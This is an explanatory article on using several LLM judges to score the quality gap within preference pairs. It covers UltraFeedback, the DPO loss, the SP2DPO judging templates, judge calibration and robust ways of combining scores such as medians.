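# Combining scores from several LLM judges to estimate preference gaps in training data

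## Preference pairs, language-model judges and the training loss

Developers train large language models partly on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Training on many thousands of pairs shifts a model towards responses of the preferred kind, usually after the model has learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. The labels show which response is better, but not how much better it is or how sure anyone can be of it. One remedy is to have several language models score the difference within each pair, combine their scores into a single number, and use that number to set how strongly the pair affects training or how far training separates the two responses.

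*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this remedy to about 60,000 preference pairs. In one example, the prompt asks whether Erin should increase or decrease the acidity of a solution to get its pH as close to zero as possible. The prompt also includes a short paragraph with the answer, which is that the more acidic a solution is, the closer its pH is to zero. The preferred response is to increase the acidity, and the rejected response is to decrease it. Ordinary preference training uses only the prompt, the two responses and the label.

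### Where the pairs come from

In the original method, people label the data by reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the one they prefer. This is slow and expensive, and by 2023 researchers were handing much of the work to strong language models, known in this role as LLM judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways to use a judge: it can compare two answers and name the better one, grade a single answer with a number, or grade with the help of a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about which answer was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They were more cautious about measuring the size of a difference, warning that separate grades may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

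Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, one of the most widely used preference datasets, with a single judge, GPT-4. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and had each one write a response. GPT-4 then gave each of the 255,864 responses separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, they gave GPT-4 a written description of what each score means, put all four responses to an instruction in the same prompt, and asked for a rationale for each score. In a separate pass, GPT-4 critiqued each response and gave it an overall rating.

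Making a preference pair requires choosing two of the four scored responses. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, produced the "binarized" version that researchers now commonly train on. They took the response with the highest mean score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They chose at random, rather than always taking the lowest-scoring response, because they wanted more variety and a harder training task. As a side effect, the difference in quality varies a great deal from pair to pair, since the rejected response may be almost as good as the preferred one or far worse.

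It is not entirely clear which score decided the winner. A paper by He and colleagues, which uses the same public dataset, describes the preferred response as the one with the highest overall score, not the highest mean. The difference matters because the data-annotation company Argilla browsed the highest-rated preferred responses and noticed a strong mismatch between their overall scores and the actual quality of the text, which the written critiques confirmed.

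UltraFeedback is three years old and still in use, and newer open datasets have kept much of its method. For the preference data of Tülu 3, a family of open models, GPT-4o alone rated answers from a pool of 22 models, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). The data for *Olmo 3* (2025), another family of open models, are more mixed. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), they include 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and 125,000 that needed no judge because the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations. The Olmo developers also reversed the Zephyr choice by taking the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, and the average over nine benchmarks rose from 56.3 to 57.4.

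### From a preference to a loss

To train on labels, one needs a rule that connects a yes-or-no preference to some underlying quality. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r$, the reward, and makes the chance that response A beats response B depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

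The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model, a network that learns from preference pairs to output $r$, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as the second stage. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the language model gives to $y$. The goal is to choose $\pi$ so as to maximise

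$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift to responses on which the reward is unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-reward answers.

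This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the results add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

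$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, and replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The reward difference becomes $\beta\Delta$ where, after regrouping the logarithms,

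$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This $\Delta$ is the implicit margin. It measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. The probability of the observed label is then $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and training minimises its negative logarithm, averaged over all pairs:

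$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so $\Delta = 0$ and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with $\Delta = 10$ has a loss of about 0.31.

The temperature $\beta$ enters the loss through the penalty on leaving the reference model. Ordinary DPO uses the same $\beta$ for every pair in a training run. Tunstall and colleagues set it to 0.1. Developers often try a few values in separate runs and keep the best, as He and colleagues did for their baseline with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

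### What a yes-or-no label loses

The label determines only the order of the two responses in $\Delta$, and the loss does not depend on how far apart they are in quality. A second pair from He and colleagues shows why this is a problem. The prompt is "Show me an image of a dog". Both replies explain that a text model cannot display pictures and suggest an image search, on sites such as Google and Unsplash. The preferred reply adds a friendly line about the beautiful dog pictures the user can find there, but few readers would object if the labels were swapped.

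With Erin's solution, one answer is right and the other is wrong, and following the wrong one would ruin her experiment. Ordinary DPO still gives this pair exactly the same loss as the dog pair at the same $\Delta$. The loss also keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, however large it already is, so it always favors pushing the two dog replies further apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the language models that scored these pairs for He and colleagues put the gap between the answers about Erin's solution near the top and the gap between the dog replies near the bottom.

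The Bradley–Terry model can represent how much better one answer is than another. If a hundred people compared Erin's two answers independently, nearly all of them would choose the same one, while the dog replies might split them close to evenly, and one could estimate the difference in reward from these proportions. UltraFeedback's binarized version has only one label for each pair, so it doesn't distinguish a near-unanimous preference from an almost even split. In a large dataset, arbitrary preferences partly cancel because they point in different directions on similar pairs. They still take up training, and those that all lean the same way, such as towards longer answers, do not cancel.

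Pairs with little or no visible gap are common. *MAPES* (2026) kept 43,080 UltraFeedback pairs that had complete ratings and an overall preference for the chosen response. The chosen response scored higher on at least one of the four aspects in only 37,663 of them. In the other 5,417, about one in eight, GPT-4's own detailed scores gave the chosen response no advantage on any aspect.

The label may also favor the wrong response. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model ranked the preferred response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of programming problems, where a syntax error or missing feature makes the worse answer easier to spot. Reward models also make mistakes, so the remaining 20–30% are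 not all bad labels, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of these disagreements come from nearly identical responses.

Scorers can also disagree because they measure different qualities. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models ranked the responses in the same order as the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A third scorer, which rates only safety, did so 45.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When one response is more helpful and the other is safer, a single label shows which was preferred but doesn't record the trade-off.

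GPT-4 scored every response before the scores were discarded, but subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's would give an unreliable estimate of the preference gap. The scores come from one judge on a coarse five-point scale, with many ties, and Argilla's inspection shows that the overall rating can be badly wrong. These are reasons to collect new scores that address the gap directly, and not to rely on one model under one set of instructions to supply them.

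### AlpacaEval 2.0

Much of the research on preference training measures success with AlpacaEval 2.0, the only benchmark on which He and colleagues report results. It consists of 805 instructions typical of what users ask a chatbot. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It is given both answers in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark is old by the standards of late 2026, with a 2023 model as both baseline and judge. It can still show which of two training methods did better on the same small model, and most of the experiments on preference gaps use it this way.

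The judge's best-known flaw is a bias toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with the baseline model, whose win rate against its own standard answers should be 50%. Asking the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in a form that closely resembles Bradley–Terry:

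$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference in quality between them. The middle term is the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the judge's length preference. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction, which may affect the two models differently. After the fit, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

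The range between concise and detailed answers narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The ranking of models moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though with so few models the improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). The correction adjusts for length but not for the judge's other preferences. It also changes only the average, not individual verdicts, which matters because *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measures how often a judge's individual verdicts flip.

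### The pipeline

Estimating gaps with several judges adds three steps before training. First, each judge scores every pair once under each prompt template, which is a fixed set of scoring instructions. He et al. used three judges and three templates, giving nine scorings per pair and about 540,000 in total. Next, a fixed rule combines each pair's scores into one number. Finally, a formula maps that number to a quantity in the training loss, which in their case is a separate $\beta$ for each pair. Training then runs as in ordinary DPO and uses the same amount of compute.

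## What a preference gap is and how a judge is asked for it

"Preference strength" can mean at least four things: the difference in quality between two responses, the share of people who would choose the preferred one, a judge's confidence that the label is right, or the importance of the difference for training. These quantities differ on harder pairs, but they look interchangeable on simpler ones, such as Erin's two answers about acidity, where all four are high, and the two dog replies, where all four are low.

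If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, almost everyone would choose the clean one, and a judge could be nearly certain that the label is right. But the difference in quality is tiny, and a model that rarely misspells words would learn almost nothing from the pair. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't reflect this, because it calculates the difference in reward only from the share of people who prefer each answer. If 99% choose the clean answer, the difference is $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6. If one answer is far more useful than the other but a tenth of readers reject it because of its tone, the difference is only about 2.2.

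People can also have strong but opposing preferences. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a tutoring dataset in which a language model answers each question in six styles, including a rigorous proof and an intuitive analogy. A student who wants one of these may find the other useless. If students split evenly between them, the Bradley–Terry difference is zero, even if every student has a strong preference. A judge that isn't told which student is asking has no reason to be confident in either label, and how much the pair matters depends on who will use the model.

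Evidence from human raters suggests how such cases arise. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of raters agreed in 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of a single attribute (92%), but in only 246 of 396 judgments of which response was better overall (62%). The study classed 21 of its 23 cases as disagreement cases, so the difference between these rates is probably larger than in ordinary data. The raters mostly saw the same differences between responses but seem to have weighed them differently. A judge could measure those differences well and still have no good answer about which response is better overall.

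How important a pair is for training also depends on the model being trained. Erin's pair has a large gap, but a model that already answers such questions correctly gains little from it. A judge that sees only the prompt and the two responses can estimate importance only in general terms.

### Category, magnitude and confidence

He and colleagues ask each judge for a category and two scores. The category is the main way in which the two responses differ, and the judge must choose exactly one of six:

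1. Safety: one response is harmful or illegal, and the other refuses or reduces the harm.
2. Factuality: one response contains false or invented claims.
3. Instruction: one response breaks an explicit requirement of the prompt.
4. Reasoning: one response argues badly.
5. Helpfulness: one response is clearer, more complete or easier to act on.
6. Style: the responses differ in tone, length or polish but have similar content.

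If several categories apply, the judge picks the highest on the list. In one prompt, a user asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The preferred response advises against it, and the rejected one says that wildlife reserves and national parks offer the chance. The rejected response is both unsafe and wrong about the parks, but safety comes first on the list, and all three judges chose it under all three templates. He and colleagues justify the order by the risk to training, because they expect errors near the top of the list to spread more broadly and to be harder to unlearn. They use the category to audit the data, and it doesn't enter the calculation of the gap.

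The gap magnitude, from 0 to 1, is the size of the difference within the chosen category. If the preferred response is slightly safer but much less helpful, the rules require the judge to choose safety and score the small difference there, so the loss of helpfulness is not recorded.

The gap confidence, also from 0 to 1, is the judge's certainty that the gap is real and that the preferred response is objectively the better one. The effective gap is the product of the two scores:

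$$g = m \times c$$

where $m$ is the magnitude and $c$ the confidence. A pair gets a high effective gap only if both scores are high, which is a cautious rule when bad labels can do harm. However, He and colleagues collect two scores precisely so that size and reliability do not collapse into one number, and the product then collapses them. A magnitude of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.2 gives 0.18, and so does a magnitude of 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9. The first pair may show a serious error or carry the wrong label, while the second is a safe but minor lesson. Training treats them identically.

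Whether the product is the right summary depends on what the judge doubts. Suppose $c$ is the probability that the gap is real, and that otherwise the two responses are equally good. The expected gap is then $c \times m + (1-c) \times 0$, which is exactly the product. But suppose the doubt is about the direction, so that with probability $1-c$ the rejected response is better by the same amount. The expected gap becomes

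$$c\,m - (1-c)\,m = (2c-1)\,m$$

The small, certain gap now has a value of 0.16, close to its product of 0.18. The large, doubtful gap has a value of −0.54, so its label is probably wrong. The definition of confidence covers both kinds of doubt, so we can't tell them apart from one number. However, He et al. keep magnitude and confidence in separate columns of their annotation file, so others could combine them differently.

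### Three templates, three questions

All three templates state that DPO will enforce a pair more strongly when its gap is large and reliable, and they instruct the judge not to treat length as a virtue or give explanations. They differ in the judge's role and in how they define the scores.

| Template | Magnitude | Confidence | Special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative auditor | Size of the difference within the category | How reliable and well defined the gap is, including whether the label is objectively justified | Keep confidence under a fixed cap if the label looks wrong or debatable |
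| Learning-signal estimator | How much a model could learn from the pair | How reliable the judgment of the gap is | Score magnitude low if a slight improvement to the rejected response would reverse the preference |
| Direct comparator | How far apart the responses are | How sure the judge is that the gap is real and the preferred response objectively better | Use low values if both responses are reasonable or the difference is mostly one of style |

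The auditor and the comparator rate magnitude as a difference in quality, while the learning-signal estimator rates it as importance for training. He and colleagues chose not to ask judges for the temperature $\beta$ directly because they thought this would mix a judgment about text with a decision about optimization. The learning-signal template partly reintroduces this mixture.

The template also changes what confidence means. Under the learning-signal template, a judge can report high confidence that a gap is negligible. GPT-5-mini gave the dog replies a magnitude of 0.05 with a confidence of 0.90 under this template, compared with a confidence of 0.60 as an auditor and 0.72 as a comparator. For a pair of rewrites of "The candidate is a highly motivated individual", its confidence was 0.70 as a learning-signal estimator but only 0.25 under each of the other templates. Qwen-Max showed the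 same pattern on both pairs, but Gemini-2.0-Flash, the third judge, did not.

The template can also change the magnitude a judge gives. One prompt asks whether a sentence saying that an award winner "is starting organization" follows from one saying that the winner "is beginning organization". GPT-5-mini put the gap between the responses at 0.70 as an auditor, 0.35 as a learning-signal estimator and 0.80 as a comparator. Neither of the other two judges changed its magnitude across the three templates.

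He and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples cannot show how often the templates disagree, but they do show that some of the disagreement comes from the wording. The three templates have partly different targets, so the median that He and colleagues take across them is the middle answer to three related questions. If the templates all measured one quantity with random errors, adding more of them would move a combined score towards the true value.

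Two instructions in the auditor template also conflict slightly. The judge must assess magnitude and confidence independently, but must score both low if it finds no objective reason for the preference. The two scores will therefore tend to both be low on doubtful pairs, and multiplying them counts the same doubt twice.

### Telling the judge which response won

Every template labels one response "Winner Response" and the other "Loser Response". Both scores run from 0 to 1, so the judge can lower its scores but cannot report that the rejected response is better. Suppose the label is wrong, the rejected response is better by 0.6, and the judge detects the error and gives a confidence of 0.2. The effective gap is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and training still pushes the model towards the worse response, though less strongly. Even with an effective gap of zero, the pair would still get a tenth of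 the maximum $\beta$.

The disagreements that Djuhera and colleagues found between labels and a reward model suggest that wrong labels are common enough for this to matter.

The alternative is to hide the label and ask for a signed score, say from −1 to 1, where a negative number means the rejected response is better. A developer could then drop pairs with negative scores or swap their labels. Signed scores also let errors cancel. If two responses are equally good and judges err by 0.1 in either direction equally often, signed scores average to zero. If the judges can report only the size of the gap, each error becomes +0.1, and the average stays at 0.1 however many judges are added.

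Telling the judge which response won can help because the label carries information (in UltraFeedback, it comes from GPT-4's detailed ratings) and because checking a verdict may be easier than reaching one. It also takes fewer calls. If the label were hidden, a careful developer would ask about each pair twice, once in each order, because judges may favor a response for its position. He et al. ask once and always put the winner first, which halves the number of calls but leaves any position bias in the scores.

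The larger worry is that a judge that is told which response was preferred will look for reasons to support that label. The pair about the award winner may be an example. Both responses answer "no". The rejected one argues, weakly, that "beginning" and "starting" have different connotations. The preferred one replaces the second sentence with an invented one about the award winner being a journalist and explains why that doesn't follow. The better response is at least debatable, and the auditor template requires low confidence for debatable labels. Yet Qwen-Max and GPT-5-mini gave a confidence of 0.90 under all three templates, and Gemini-2.0-Flash gave 0.70. One example can't show that the disclosed label caused these scores, and He and colleagues report no run with the labels hidden.

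### Other ways to ask

SP²DPO asks the judge for the gap directly. In a single call, the judge sees both responses and returns a number for the size of the difference. The scale has no fixed reference points, so one judge's 0.6 may mean the same as another's 0.8.

Subtracting separate scores is practical because ratings of four responses give gaps for all six possible pairs. It also avoids telling the judge which response won. Its weakness is that the scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in scores, and subtraction removes that part. The correlation with reference scores was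 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within a prompt, so a judge can look adequate on the usual overall correlation and still measure gaps badly.

GPT-5 could often distinguish responses that it had scored equally when rating them separately. When Landesberg showed it both responses together for 7,000 pairs and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Accuracy rose with the reference gap, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones. A few hundred of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates the overall figures. The result supports showing a judge both responses at once, as SP²DPO does, but it concerns the choice of a winner, not the accuracy of a numerical gap.

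A judge can also give its verdict in words. Arena-Hard-Auto, a chatbot benchmark, offers five options: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, and B is significantly better. These labels are easier to apply consistently than scores such as 0.6 and 0.7, and they show which response the judge prefers, if either. But they distinguish only two sizes of gap, and a developer must decide how many "slightly better" verdicts should equal one "significantly better". Benchmarks often ignore the size of the gap. For example, the Arena-Hard-Auto win rate described by He and colleagues counts slight and significant wins equally.

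More grades can also make a judge worse at picking the better response. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested verdicts with two, three and five grades on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known labels. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% with two grades, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five, with a tie counting as half a point. The paper did not test whether the extra grades reflected the size of the gap.

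The remaining methods use information that the judge's written answer leaves out. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the verdict is a single letter, a developer can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" and use them as a preference probability. The result is continuous, so ties are rare, and it requires no extra computation. But it measures the judge's confidence rather than the size of the difference, so the judge might give 0.99 whether the worse response contains a spelling mistake or a dangerous error.

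A high probability doesn't guarantee a stable verdict either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that assess search results, describes judges that assign high confidence to their verdicts but change their preference when the two passages are swapped.

Developers without access to token probabilities can estimate a similar probability by asking the judge repeatedly. Puech and colleagues sampled 16 choices from GPT-6-luna for each pair of tutoring answers, covering both orders and both ways of assigning the letters A and B. They turned each pair's choices into a probability, then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the probabilities for all 15 pairs of the six answers to a question. This puts the six answers on one scale, but it requires 16 samples per pair and still infers the size of a gap from how consistently the judge chooses. If the judge prefers the clean spelling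 16 times out of 16, the fitted gap will be large.

### Averaging over a judge's scores

Token probabilities can also refine numerical scores. Normally a developer records the score that the judge is most likely to write. Wang and colleagues instead took the mean of all possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the weighted means are 7.4 and 6.6, a gap of 0.8.

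The mean picked the right winner more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, datasets and prompts. With separate scores on a nine-point scale and no written reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean found the right winner in 72% of those. Switching to a 99-point scale did not reduce ties by itself, as GPT-4o's most likely scores then tied on 20% of pairs.

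Asking the judge to reason before scoring usually made the method worse. Judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the mean. The reasoning commits the judge to one line of argument, and the scores then bunch around a single value. For GPT-4o scoring single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results lend some support to He and colleagues' ban on explanations, although they record only the written score. The models tested date from 2024, and the results may not apply to newer models that reason at length.

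A developer who wants gap sizes should also be careful about which number to take from this method. To compare two responses with scores $X_1$ and $X_2$, Wang and colleagues divide the mean difference by a measure of its spread:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X_1 - X_2]}{\mathbb{E}|X_1 - X_2| + \mathrm{sd}(X_1 - X_2)}$$

In the example above, this ratio is about 0.54. It is 1 if the judge is certain that one response deserves an 8 and the other a 7, and also if the judge is certain of a 9 and a 3. The ratio suits its original purpose of predicting the winner with a suitable degree of certainty. The plain difference between the means measures the size of the gap better, and the ratio could serve as a separate confidence score.

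### How far to trust a judge's confidence

SP²DPO relies on judges' stated confidence. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size.

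Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models for a verdict and their confidence in it on JudgeBench's 350 difficult pairs, each with one correct response and one subtly wrong one. Most models were overconfident. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The most accurate judges were better calibrated. Qwen3-235B, for example, was right 77.4% of the time, with an error of 12 points. Several models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, with Mistral-Nemo as low as 20.3%, so the scoring probably counts other outcomes besides wrong choices as failures and may exaggerate the overconfidence. None of SP²DPO's three judges was among the 14.

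Stated confidence can still be better calibrated than token probabilities. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to estimate the probability that A was better than B, the average calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a more basic fault in GPT-4. Its agreement with people did not rise reliably with its confidence, whether that confidence was estimated from token probabilities or from prompts that imitate different human annotators.

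The most recent evidence is more encouraging. Puech and colleagues compared GPT-6-luna with two of the authors on 204 pairs of tutoring answers. The judge agreed with one author on 74.0% of the pairs and with the other on 73.0%, while the two authors agreed with each other on 69.6%. The judge's confidence, which was calculated from its 16 sampled choices rather than stated by the judge, predicted how often the authors chose the answer it preferred. But a confidence score can rank pairs correctly and still be too high for all of them.

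The effective gap is the magnitude multiplied by the judge's confidence, so the confidence values matter as well as their order. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models mostly state confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. If a judge never goes below 0.8, confidence can reduce the gap by at most a fifth, and the effective gap stays close to the magnitude. The SP²DPO templates counter this by requiring low values for debatable pairs, and in the published examples confidence ranges from 0.25 to 1.00, still mostly in steps of 0.05. A developer could also have people label a few hundred pairs, then replace each stated confidence with the judge's observed accuracy at that level. Although He and colleagues suggest a small human audit of this kind, they used the judges' numbers as given.

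## Combining the scores by means, medians and other robust rules

Three judges under three templates produce nine effective gaps for each pair, but training needs a single temperature β. He and colleagues combine the nine in three steps:

1. For each judge, take the median (the middle value) of the effective gaps from the three templates.
2. Convert that median into a temperature on a straight line, from 0.03 for a gap of 0 to 0.3 for a gap of 1.
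3. Take the mean of the three judges' temperatures.

If $g_{ijk}$ is the effective gap that judge $j$ gives pair $i$ under template $k$, the rule is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Big[0.03 + 0.27 \times \operatorname{median}_k\, g_{ijk}\Big]$$

The pair about the award winner, where the judges disagreed moderately, shows how this works:

| Judge | Auditor | Learning signal | Comparator | Median gap | β |
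|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.63 | 0.315 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.200 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.143 |

The mean of the last column is 0.189, the β used in training for this pair. Because the conversion is linear, converting the mean of the three median gaps (0.59) gives the same β.

Simpler rules give similar results here. The mean of all nine gaps is 0.565, for a β of about 0.183. It is lower because it includes GPT-5-mini's 0.315, which the median leaves out. The median of all nine is 0.63, for a β of about 0.200. It is higher because it ignores how far Gemini's three scores fall below the middle. The three rules give β values that differ by at most 0.017, while single judges differ by up to 0.081, so for this pair the choice of judge matters much more than the choice of rule.

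### How much damage a bad score can do

He and colleagues chose the median to guard against a template that gives a faulty result. In an invented example, one judge using three templates gives the same pair effective gaps of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90. The mean is 0.337, more than five times the median of 0.06. The median would still be 0.06 if the largest gap were 0.07 or 1.

The breakdown point measures this kind of protection. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, define it as the largest fraction of values that one could replace with anything at all without being able to move the result arbitrarily far. For the median of $n$ values it is

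$$\frac{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor}{n}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 1/3 for three values and 4/9 for nine, and it approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because a single extreme value can move it any distance. Some authors use the smallest fraction that does cause a breakdown, which is 2/3 for the median of three and 1/3 for the mean of three. Under either convention, the median of three withstands one bad value but not two.

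Effective gaps lie between 0 and 1, so bad scores can't push their mean to infinity. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that the definition of the breakdown point can be adapted for bounded quantities. For gaps, the simplest measure is how far a given number of bad scores can move the result. One bad score out of three can move the mean by up to 1/3, but it can't move the median outside the range of the other two scores.

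The three-step rule uses a median to protect against bad scores within each judge, but not across judges. If each judge gives a bad score under one template, three scores are bad in total, and β will still reflect the good ones. But two bad scores from the same judge can shift that judge's median by any amount, and the mean over judges then passes a third of the error on to β. The median of all nine scores would withstand any four bad ones.

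In the worst case, a judge always returns 1, which raises the pair's β by 0.27/3, or 0.09, if the correct gap is 0. For the two dog replies, the judges' median gaps are 0.18, 0.072 and 0.07, and β is 0.059. If Gemini-2.0-Flash returned 1 under every template, β would rise to 0.143, and training would treat a trivial difference about as strongly as Gemini alone rated the award-winner pair.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, worked out how occasional failures affect a mean over judges. Suppose judge $j$ fails on a fraction $\alpha_j$ of its scorings, gives an average score of $\mu_j$ when it fails, and is right on average the rest of the time. If the true gap is $g$, the mean over $J$ judges has an average error of

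$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j\,(\mu_j - g)$$

If the true gap is 0.1 and every judge fails 5% of the time, returning 1 when it does, the average error is 0.045 whether the panel has three judges or thirty. Adding judges reduces random noise but not this bias. Acharya and colleagues prove that the bias has no upper limit when scores can be any size, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it can't exceed the average failure rate. A small average error can still hide large errors on a few pairs, which is the greater danger for training.

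Their system records a score of zero when a judge's output doesn't follow the required format. Across 13 open-weight judges, this happened 0.6% of the time on one dataset and 3.4% on another. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of the multilingual prompts. He et al. avoid false zeros by dropping any pair that lacks a complete set of valid scores, which removed 1,063 of 61,023 pairs (1.7%). Providers' content filters caused some of these failures, so the dropped pairs probably include more than their share of unsafe material.

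Acharya and colleagues then replaced up to 50% of the genuine scores with artificial errors and compared the mean with the geometric median. When each judge rates several qualities at once, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. With a single score per judge, it is the ordinary median. The geometric median beat the mean by about 19% when the errors were random extremes. The mean is better when the noise is bell-shaped, so the choice depends on the kind of errors judges make.

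### Whether to take the median over judges as well

Replacing the last step with a median would protect β against one faulty judge. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, combines three judges this way so that two judges outweigh one that is unusually strict or lenient. If the judges score an item 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that none of them gave. In a comparison covering 168,383 sets of three scores, using the mean would have changed more than half of the scores for the two qualities that require the most professional judgment by more than 0.05.

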